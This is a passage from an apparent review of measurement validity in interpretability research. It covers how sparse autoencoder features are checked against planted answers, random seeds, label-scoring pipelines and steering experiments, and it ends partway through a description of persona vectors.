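The reply works well against memorisation. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a probe can only guess the random tag of a word that wasn't in its training data. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of words in the test set that also appeared in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps also scored poorly on names that weren't in their training data.

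Inherited structure is harder to detect. Heap and colleagues' scorer judged labels on tokens in real text, and a latent that detects "the" will do so in any text. The probes for latitude and longitude predicted places held back from training, and they still accounted for 38% of the variation when the inputs had passed through random layers. A new test set helps only if it breaks the connection the researcher is worried about. If she suspects that a latent labelled "deception" only detects words like "lie" and "trick", she needs stories of deception that don't use those words.

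### Features planted as directions

Negative controls can't show how much a method misses. For this, someone has to know what is there, and the easiest way is to generate the activations artificially. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and the correct number to activate, and counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to some latent's direction was above 0.8.

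When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. One found 3 features out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. It differs from the design that found 3 mainly in that it keeps exactly 20 latents for every vector, rather than 20 on average. When the features had very unequal frequencies, as they probably do in language, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

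This kind of planted answer could reintroduce circularity, because the researchers built the data as sparse sums of directions, which is exactly what an SAE assumes. If every SAE had passed, they would have learned only that SAEs work when their assumption is true, not whether it is true of a language model. Heap and colleagues report a pass of this kind, in which SAEs recovered planted directions almost perfectly as long as the sparsity penalty was neither too high nor too low. A failure is more informative because the data fit the SAEs' assumption, so a false assumption can't be the cause. The high variance explained also shows that an SAE can score well on reconstruction while finding almost none of the right directions.

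Still, the test may be harder than real life in one respect. Suppose all strengths are 1. If an encoder detects a feature by taking the dot product with its direction, the 20 active features add random interference with a typical size of $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$. About 40 absent features will then score above 1, along with about 10 of the 20 present ones. For the Gemma SAEs, with 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation puts about 5 absent latents and 80 present ones above 1. Interference was therefore a much larger problem in the artificial data. TopK's success shows that the features could be found when they were equally common, but the 7–9% shouldn't be read as an estimate of what SAEs recover from a real model.

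### Languages with a known grammar

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, planted the structure in the training text but did not control how the network represented it. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages: correctly nested brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, and a fragment of English with six parts of speech. More than 99% of the strings the networks produced were valid, so the networks had learned something equivalent to the rules.

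These rules come from linguists and computer scientists and aren't stated in terms of directions or sparsity. An SAE trained on such a network could easily have failed to find anything that matched them, but Menon and colleagues found many matches. In the bracket language, one latent was active only when the number of open brackets passed a threshold, and others paired each opening bracket with the one that closed it. In the arithmetic language, a latent was active exactly when one more expression would complete the string. In English, there were latents for each part of speech.

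The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the SAE. SAEs that kept a fixed number of latents usually found interpretable latents, but SAEs trained with the traditional sparsity penalty consistently did not. Menon and colleagues also replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and counted how often the output was still valid. For English, the average share of valid outputs ranged from 92% to less than 1% for SAEs with a fixed number of latents, depending only on the normalisation. Without a known grammar to check against, someone who picked a bad setting might have concluded that the network didn't represent parts of speech.

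The researchers then tested whether the network used the information in the latents. If the arithmetic latent means "one more expression needed", forcing it on should make the network stop after one more expression. They gave the network unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and set the latent to its largest value, to zero and to the negative of its largest value. The network added the correct number of expressions at every setting. Changing the adjective latent also had no visible effect on the English output, although in this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective.

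Menon and colleagues conclude that these latents correlate with the grammar without affecting the output. That seems right for these latents, but it leaves open what the network does use. It must keep count somehow to finish the strings correctly. It may store the count across several latents, so that changing one is not enough to change the output. We can work out from a known grammar what information the network needs, but not where the network stores it.

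To get latents that do affect the output, the researchers added a term to the SAE's loss. It takes the latent activations $l_1$ and $l_2$ of two similar tokens, mixes them in proportion $\lambda$, and penalises the SAE unless the network's outputs $g$ mix in the same proportion:

$$g\left(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\right) \approx \lambda\, g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(l_2)$$

With this term, changing the adjective latent did shift the output in the direction the grammar predicts, but many of the resulting sentences were ungrammatical. The method found latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, not for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and it found none in the other two languages.

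Menon and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The new term rewards latents whose effect on the output is close to linear. The rules for what can follow an adjective, a verb or an adverb are the same everywhere in a sentence, so the network can compute them with nearly linear steps. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object, and to compute that the network must use attention, its mechanism for combining information from different positions, which is highly nonlinear. So the training rule had selected the kind of feature that it could find. The researchers could notice this only because they had a complete list of the parts of speech and could see that half of it was missing, and nobody has such a list for a chatbot.

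### Dictionaries built from labels

An intermediate option for real language models is to choose a narrow task, decide which properties of the text matter for it, and build a dictionary of those properties from labelled examples. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use such supervised dictionaries as a standard for judging SAEs.

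Take the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. The properties that matter are who receives the drink, who gives it, and which name comes first. One way to find a direction for "Mary receives" is to average the activations over many sentences in which she does, and subtract the average over all sentences:

$$v_{\text{Mary receives}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{Mary receives}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

If adding up three such directions reconstructs the activations well, and swapping one of them changes the answer as expected, the researcher has a dictionary known to work for this task. She can then test whether an SAE, which never saw the labels, performs as well. Heap and colleagues cite a follow-up paper by Makelov whose title reports that SAEs match supervised features for steering on the indirect object task.

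The researcher chose the three properties in the supervised dictionary and chose to add them together. Nobody put them into the network, so the dictionary isn't a known answer in the same sense as a planted one. If the network really has a single direction for "Mary receives and comes first", an SAE that finds it will disagree with the supervised dictionary, as dictionary B disagreed with dictionary A about the coloured shapes. That disagreement alone shouldn't count against the SAE. A fairer test is how well each dictionary controls the network's output, since the researcher's choice of properties doesn't guarantee that hers will do better.

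### A circuit known in advance

Even a very small planted circuit can expose a weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system with one binary input $X$. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. So the output always equals $X$, and the correct circuit contains both components.

On a faithfulness test that sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit with only $A$ gets a perfect score, because $A$ alone can perform the task. The circuit with only $B$ and the correct circuit, which contains both, also get perfect scores. Preferring the smallest circuit rejects the correct one and leaves a tie between the other two. Testing whether each component is necessary also fails, because when either one is disabled the other still performs the task, so neither appears necessary.

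Setting one component to a value it wouldn't otherwise have does distinguish the two circuits. When $X$ is 0 and a researcher forces $A$ to 1, the real output becomes 1. The circuit with only $B$ predicts 0, so it fails, and forcing $B$ to 1 eliminates the circuit with only $A$. Adding tests can only reduce the set of explanations that predict every result correctly. The test to add is easy to see in this system, but in a large network the backup might operate only on certain inputs, and a researcher who doesn't know about it has no obvious reason to test those inputs.

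How useful a larger planted circuit is as a test depends on how it was planted. Suppose a researcher trains a network so that patching any of the chosen components changes the output as it should under her algorithm. A discovery method based on patching would then be looking for the very property she trained into the network. If it passed, she would learn that it can find circuits that respond cleanly to patching, which is worth knowing, but networks trained on ordinary text may not contain circuits like that. The same problem arises if she compiles a program into weights, gives each variable its own direction, and then tests a method that looks for directions. Menon and colleagues avoided this problem with the bracket language because they fixed only the text and left its representation to be learned in training, but as a result they know less about what the network contains.

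## Repeating the measurement and changing the method

Regnault could reject a type of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, because two thermometers of that type gave different readings in the same bath. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test by training two SAEs on the same activations and comparing the dictionaries.

A realist about features should expect two SAEs that both find a network's features to find the same ones, even if they were trained with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting weights. If a network has a feature for legal disclaimers, the feature was there before anyone trained an SAE, and the choice of seed can't have changed it. A strict operationalist needn't expect the SAEs to agree. For him, the seed is part of the procedure that defines the features, so two seeds define two sets of features, much as Bridgman's two procedures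 defined two kinds of length. He may find it convenient when the sets agree, but he has no grounds for calling a disagreement an error.

The realist isn't committed to agreement between bad instruments, so a disagreement counts against her view only if it persists as SAEs improve.

### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the two differed only in their starting weights.

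Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this rule, 42% of the latents were shared. The threshold similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is well above chance. The activations have 768 dimensions, so the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, wrote on its blog that the threshold excludes over 99% of the latents whose two pairings disagree. (The blog reported 53% shared latents for its pair of SAEs.) For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3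 8B, only 30% were shared. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Adding seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents looked interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who had trained only one of the two SAEs could not have told from the label score that the other would miss this latent.

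Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. This is reasonable for the SAEs they tested, but the amount of overlap depended a good deal on the type of SAE. Those with the traditional sparsity penalty overlapped more than those that keep the $k$ largest activations.

### What the unstable latents have in common

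An overlap of 42% could mean that every latent has a 42% chance of turning up again, or that 42% of them always do and the rest never do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they estimated

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a direction at least 0.7 similar to latent } i}{95}$$

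Most latents reappeared in either nearly all or almost none of the other SAEs. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other SAEs. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% figure, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied another model and required only a similar decoder direction for a match.

Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable latents, which were active less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Their labels contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

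The unstable latents lay mostly in a lower-dimensional region, and the regions found with different seeds closely matched. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data in 32 dimensions to show how this could happen. They planted 80 features in general directions and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs found the plane each time but divided it up differently.

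This lets the realist keep part of her position. She can say that the network really has the plane, and that the particular directions within it come from the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues note that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

They also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share fell sharply, even though label scores could still be high. Reappearance therefore distinguished a trained model from a random one, which label scores had failed to do in the experiments by Heap and colleagues.

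Stability across seeds still doesn't test whether a latent is a basic unit of the network. In the example with three inputs, the diagonal composite belongs to the sparsest dictionary of three latents, so well-trained SAEs should find it whatever their seed. Greater stability can also come with poorer reconstruction. SAEs with the traditional penalty had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but at a similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the $k$-largest design.

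SAEs can also reconstruct activations about equally well while learning different dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, training on 50 million tokens brought reconstruction very close to the reference's, but only 29% of the latents had a strict match. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% matched. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries will converge as the data grow if the training objective has a single best dictionary and training finds it. The results with different seeds give some reason to doubt that real SAEs meet both conditions.

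### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Researchers also choose the dictionary size, which the network doesn't determine. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs of different sizes converge on a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units don't divide further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

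To compare two SAEs of different sizes, they matched each latent in the larger one to the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no counterpart in the smallest with a similarity above 0.7. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, roughly half of the gap between the two SAEs, so the smaller SAE had missed some of what those latents captured.

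This is consistent with realism, since 768 latents can't be expected to cover everything in GPT-2. If each latent could match only one other, at least half of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE would have no match. Between SAEs of the same size, Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of the latents. Those SAEs were small and trained with the traditional penalty, which probably explains much of the difference from the 42% for Pythia.

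Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with realism. They trained one SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of another. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents" from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein became a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Leask and colleagues see the Einstein latent as a composite that the sparsity penalty favours, like the latents for coloured shapes in dictionary B.

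The meta-SAE is built to write directions as sparse sums, so it would have produced some decomposition of almost any set of directions. The researchers therefore needed evidence from outside the method. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents, it picked that latent's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size, which were trained without the large dictionary. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest might be noise, or it might be information the meta-latents miss, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

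### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most developed recent realist reply. They turn the linear representation hypothesis into a precise postulate, prove what follows from it, and check the consequences on real models.

The postulate is that the activations for every possible input $x$ have the form

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

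The directions $a_i$ are the atoms, and the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative. At most $K$ of them are above zero for any one input. The atoms must also satisfy

$$\lVert Av \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. This prevents a small group of atoms from cancelling one another out, so that each input has only one description in terms of $K$ atoms. It plays the same role as the condition on the spark of a dictionary.

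Their uniqueness theorem concerns rival dictionaries with $m$ directions, at most $k$ of them active at once, that also describe $f$ exactly and satisfy the condition on cancelling. It assumes that the inputs are rich. For any choice of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs that use only those atoms, at strengths varied enough that no finite set of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. Then a rival must be identical to the atoms, apart from their order, if

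- it has the same size and the same number of active directions ($m = M$ and $k = K$), or
- it has fewer active directions ($k < K$), or
- it is smaller and has fewer than twice as many active directions ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$).

So a smaller dictionary could replace the atoms only by using at least twice as many directions on some input.

The theorem doesn't apply to the two dictionaries for coloured shapes, because the toy texts aren't rich. Each colour or shape is either fully present or absent. So even if dictionary A, which has five latents and uses two at a time, is the atomic dictionary, dictionary B can also describe the activations perfectly with six latents, using one at a time. If a text could have red at a strength of 0.3 and circle at 0.9, A could still describe it, but B couldn't, because every direction in B contains equal amounts of colour and shape, and so does any sum of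 them.

It is still an open question how rich real text is. The theorem covers all possible inputs, including ones nobody has written, so it doesn't matter that few texts are about both Fortran and milkvetch. Concepts that entail other concepts are harder to accommodate. Any text about jazz is also about music, so no input has jazz among its atoms without also having music.

A real SAE is also far too small to hold every atom, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues deal with this in what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. Then a dictionary of size $m$ comes close to recovering atom $i$ whenever

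$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The proof assumes that the dictionary uses the right number of active latents and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. No atom may always accompany another, and the strengths must spread over their whole range. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the SAE should pick up the commonest atoms first and keep them as it adds rarer ones. A further theorem covers concepts such as music and jazz. It guarantees latents that are active on the right texts, though their directions may differ from the atoms. (The researchers used AI to prove the final theorems and provide checks in Lean, a language for verifying proofs.)

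Three predictions follow.

- Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data should share latents for whatever is common in both.
- Large enough SAEs should have latents for both general concepts and their special cases.

As SAEs grow, a general latent often splits into narrower ones and disappears. The theory's last prediction is that the general latent should come back in a still larger SAE.

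Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. For the first prediction, they took the SAEs with 4,096 latents and looked for matches in SAEs of five larger sizes, doubling from 8,192 to 131,072 latents. About 73% of the directions for Google's model and 69% for Nvidia's had a match above 0.7 at all five sizes. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

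For the second, they trained SAEs on five different selections of text, including one made up only of datasets built from Wikipedia and one with no such datasets. Pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

The third test used categories that people had defined in advance, such as cities and their countries, biological species, and words by their first letters. On average, recovery was best at the two largest sizes. For words starting with "a", a general latent disappeared and then returned. The table gives, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which the latent for "a" was active.

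| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the general latent. The dip went away when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest one. So at least some splitting may come from allowing too few active latents, rather than from dictionary size.

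### Reconciling stable and unstable results

The two sets of percentages conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues asked how much of a small SAE reappeared in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues asked how much of a larger SAE was already in a smaller one. Suppose that 3,000 of a small SAE's 4,096 latents have matches in an SAE with 131,072. Then 73% of the small SAE's latents reappear in the large one, but about 128,000 of the large SAE's latents are new.

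Rarity explains part of the seed results too. If an SAE finds the common atoms reliably and uses its remaining latents on mixtures of rarer ones, different seeds could easily produce different mixtures. That fits the finding that unstable GPT-2 latents are active less than half as often as stable ones. It also fits the drop in overlap as dictionaries grew, because a larger dictionary covers rarer atoms. But none of the three predictions is about seeds, so the theory doesn't predict an unstable share of 10% or 58%.

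The theorem doesn't predict 70% either. If the atoms' frequencies fall off with the square of their rank, it guarantees that an SAE with 4,096 latents recovers on the order of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ atoms, up to an unknown constant factor. Peng and colleagues report simulations in which SAEs recovered far more than this, and they suspect a stronger guarantee is provable. For now, the prediction that many latents should persist is fairly loose, though a result of 2% would have counted against it.

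The results also come from different kinds of network. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and its developers train it so that similar texts get similar lists. The SAEs in the studies of seeds and in the work by Leask and colleagues used activations from the middle of language models, where each token has its own list and the model is still computing with it. An embedding model's finished summaries might well be tidier than these intermediate activations. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream of a language model as a natural next test.

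Which units are basic also remains unsettled. Leask and colleagues broke down the latents of a large SAE into combinations of directions resembling a smaller SAE's latents, and concluded that the large SAE's latents were composites. Peng and colleagues treated the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms and broke down the smaller SAEs' latents into those. A latent related to "transform" in the smaller SAE became a mixture of the ordinary word, the *Transformers* films, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. On this account, the smaller SAE's latents are the composites, or "molecules". Both teams managed to write one set of directions as sums of another, so being able to do this doesn't show which view is right. The first-letter test is better evidence because we can tell which words begin with "a" without using an SAE.

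### Redrawing the examples behind a score

Researchers can repeat the scoring of a latent's label even when the SAE and the latent stay the same. Van der Ben and colleagues did this for about 250 latents per experiment on each of two models, changing one part of the pipeline at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the label, or the wording of the label. The table shows how well the scores agreed for Pythia-160M. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores comes from stable differences between latents. The purity score measures whether a latent's strong activations occur only on the concept in its label.

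| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Some disagreement between collections may be legitimate, since a latent for legal phrases should behave differently on computer code. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where the random draw shouldn't matter. The ten latents with the best simulation, detection or purity scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, so using such a score to choose latents for closer study is largely random.

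Averages were much steadier. The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections. This isn't a contradiction, because the agreement statistic depends on how much latents really differ. Suppose that their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and each redraw adds noise of 0.05. Agreement is then

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.04$$

but the average over 250 latents has an error of only about $0.05/\sqrt{250} \approx 0.003$. (These figures are invented.) Low agreement therefore undermines rankings of latents more than it undermines averages.

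Comparisons between types of SAE, which use averages, have a different weakness because the four pipeline choices together accounted for more variation than the type of SAE did, on every score and both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ordering of SAE types also depended on the score. A standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation and by 0.01 on fuzzing. If two papers rank SAE designs using different texts or scores, the differences they report may come from their pipelines.

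van der Ben and colleagues recommend rerunning the scoring on several draws and reporting the agreement. Comparing the labels won't do as a shortcut, because labels stayed similar in wording while their scores changed. Their own results come from one layer per model and a single scorer model, so the exact shares could well differ elsewhere.

### What a reading has to state

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, builds the redraw into the measurement. He skips SAEs and reads the model's own neurons, which involves no second network and so no second seed. A neuron's activation still varies from one text to the next, so any reading depends on which texts the researcher used. He argues that a reading counts as a measurement only if it states

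1. the population of texts, written down in advance
2. a unit, based on how much the reading varies when someone draws new texts from that population
3. evidence from checks that the numbers reflect the model's response, and not just the texts or the arithmetic
4. for comparisons between stages of training, the smallest change it can detect.

His example is Python code and OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. To find out how its neurons respond to a `for` loop, a program generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains real `for` loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, for instance inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code. Names, nesting, length and nearby constructs vary at the rates found in a large body of public Python. For each neuron, the profile is

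$$\frac{\text{mean activation on A} - \text{mean activation on B}}{\text{standard deviation on C}}$$

A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop, beyond its response to the word, by twice its normal variation.

Wilam then generates a second set of prompts and recomputes the profile. The unit of noise is the distance between the two profiles, $d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$, where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. If the two runs have a similarity of 0.98, $d$ is 0.2. Two constructs whose profiles have a similarity of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart, or five units, so redrawing the prompts is unlikely to explain the difference.

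Nine checks come before any reading of the numbers, but only two can block it. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of a single set. If either produces a profile as large as the real one, Wilam says that nobody should read anything from the numbers. The other seven limit what a researcher may claim. One of them tests how the profile changes with a different mixture of names, nesting and so on. For a typical construct, it moved by 2.34 noise units, so the choice of population mattered more than random sampling and is worth recording. The noise unit somewhat understates the noise, since both runs use the same eight basic versions of each construct and vary only their surroundings.

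The method benefits from a construct with an outside definition, since Python's grammar determines whether something is a `for` loop regardless of what the neurons do. A researcher who wanted a profile for deception could copy the procedure, but she would have to decide for herself which texts belong in set A, and she could not find out by redrawing that she had decided badly.

### Several traits and several methods

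Repeating a measurement with the same method, however carefully, can't separate the effect of the method from the thing being measured. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix addresses this by showing the correlations between every pair of scores when at least two traits are each measured with at least two methods.

Suppose a researcher scores 500 texts for deception and for sarcasm. For each trait, she gets one score from a probe and another from an SAE latent with a matching label. All the numbers in this matrix are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities, which come from repeating each score.

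| | Deception, probe | Sarcasm, probe | Deception, latent | Sarcasm, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Sarcasm, probe | 0.55 | (0.90) | | |
| Deception, latent | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.85) | |
| Sarcasm, latent | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske first check that different methods of measuring the same trait correlate well above zero. Here the correlations are 0.45 for deception and 0.60 for sarcasm, so both pass. If the researcher had measured only deception, she would probably have stopped at this point and reported that two independent methods agree.

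Each of these values should also be higher than the correlations between different traits. Sarcasm passes this test, because 0.60 is the highest correlation between any two different scores, but deception fails. The deception latent correlates almost as strongly with the sarcasm probe (0.40) as with the deception probe (0.45), so it hardly distinguishes the two traits. The deception probe also correlates more strongly with the sarcasm probe (0.55) than with the deception latent, which is supposed to measure the same trait. Some correlation between the traits is natural, since liars and sarcastic writers both say false things, but the deception scores seem to reflect the method and a general sense of "not literally true" at least as much as deception.

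A little algebra shows how a bias that two methods share can look like agreement. Let the score for trait $t$ from method $m$ be

$$x_{tm} = a\,T_t + b\,M_m + e_{tm}$$

where $T_t$ is the trait, $M_m$ is a bias that affects everything the method measures, and $e_{tm}$ is noise. Give all of the scores, traits and biases a variance of 1, and let the traits be unrelated to each other and to the biases. If the two methods' biases have a correlation of $c$, then

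$$\text{same trait, different methods: } a^2 + b^2c \qquad \text{different traits, different methods: } b^2c$$

With $a^2 = 0.1$, $b^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the two methods' deception scores correlate at 0.5, but the trait contributes only 0.1 of this. The other 0.4 comes from shared bias, which might arise because both methods give higher scores to longer texts. A researcher who measures only deception sees the 0.5 and is encouraged. If she also measures sarcasm, she finds that the deception score from one method correlates at 0.4 with the sarcasm score from the other, and can work out that only 0.1 of the agreement is left for the trait.

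This bias shows up in the matrix only because it affects both traits. If the deceptive texts used to train the probe happened to be long, and the latent for deception also responded to length, the two deception scores would agree with each other and with nothing else in the matrix. She could find the problem by adding length as a third trait, but only if she thought to check it.

One group matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models and found good agreement, which suggested that the same features continue from layer to layer. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, which may have contributed to the agreement.

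If two directions each keep a similarity of $s$ to a common starting direction, and training adds unrelated components to them, their similarity to each other is about $s^2$. At $s = 0.84$, this is about 0.7, which counts as a match under the usual threshold even if the two SAEs learned nothing in common. Nobody has reported how far the Gemma Scope latents moved from their starting directions, so the agreement between layers may be mostly genuine. Paulo and Belrose say only that this agreement probably depends on the seed, and they learned about the seed from a private conversation, not from the matched latents.

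## Interventions and practical tasks as outside checks

Two deception scores can agree because both respond to text length. Changing a model's activations and observing what it then writes provides more independent evidence. If a researcher amplifies a latent labelled "deception" and the model starts to lie, neither the latent's definition nor its label guaranteed that result.

Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe was very accurate, but steering along its direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

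Anthropic's researchers have used steering as this kind of check. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes a 2024 study from the company: "To verify our feature interpretations, we ran qualitative feature steering experiments". Ronge and colleagues adopt a working definition in which part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input, and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output. A label written from activating texts addresses only the first condition. Templeton and colleagues' latent for "transit infrastructure" illustrates the second. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, it answered "Walk". With the latent set to five times its maximum, the model answered "Walk across the bridge".

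### When steering stops being independent

Steering is a weaker check if the researcher trained the direction to produce the effect, if the effect appears only at strengths that ordinary text never produces, or if the judge scores the output using the same description the researcher used to build the direction.

Strength matters partly because the researcher chooses it. Suppose that 60% of correctly labelled latents pass a steering test and 2% of wrongly labelled ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that the label is right by 30. But if she tries 20 strengths and accepts a success at any of them, and a wrong label has an independent 5% chance at each, it will pass with probability

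$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Even if every correct label passed, a pass would now multiply the odds that a label is correct by less than 1.6. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs. Basic steering worked, but the outcome depended on the layer, steering strength and context, so a researcher looking for a success has many settings to try.

A further problem with very high strengths, such as ten times a latent's maximum, is that they put the network in a state that no text in the dataset produced. For example, suppose a "bridge" latent's activation reaches at most 40 on real text. If setting it to 20 raises mentions of bridges from 1% of answers to 6%, that is fairly good evidence about its ordinary role. If setting it to 400 puts a bridge in every answer, the result is more striking but is weaker evidence about what the latent does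 at 20.

A direction can also affect the output without any later layer using it as a concept. The residual stream is a running total, so whatever a researcher adds to it halfway through the model also reaches the output layer directly. If the direction lines up with the output weights for the word "bridge", the model will write "bridge" more often. This direct path explains repetition of the word more easily than it explains a change in the answer's meaning, such as a sensible route that includes a bridge.

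### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

1. A researcher names a trait and describes it.
2. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions (be sycophantic, don't be sycophantic), questions likely to bring the trait out, and a marking scheme.
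3. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge model applies the marking scheme, and the researchers discard answers that don't show the behaviour the instructions asked for.
4. They average the activations over each group of answers and subtract:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{trait}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no trait}]$$

5. They steer the model by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and the judge scores the new answers with the same marking scheme. A negative $\alpha$ should suppress the trait.

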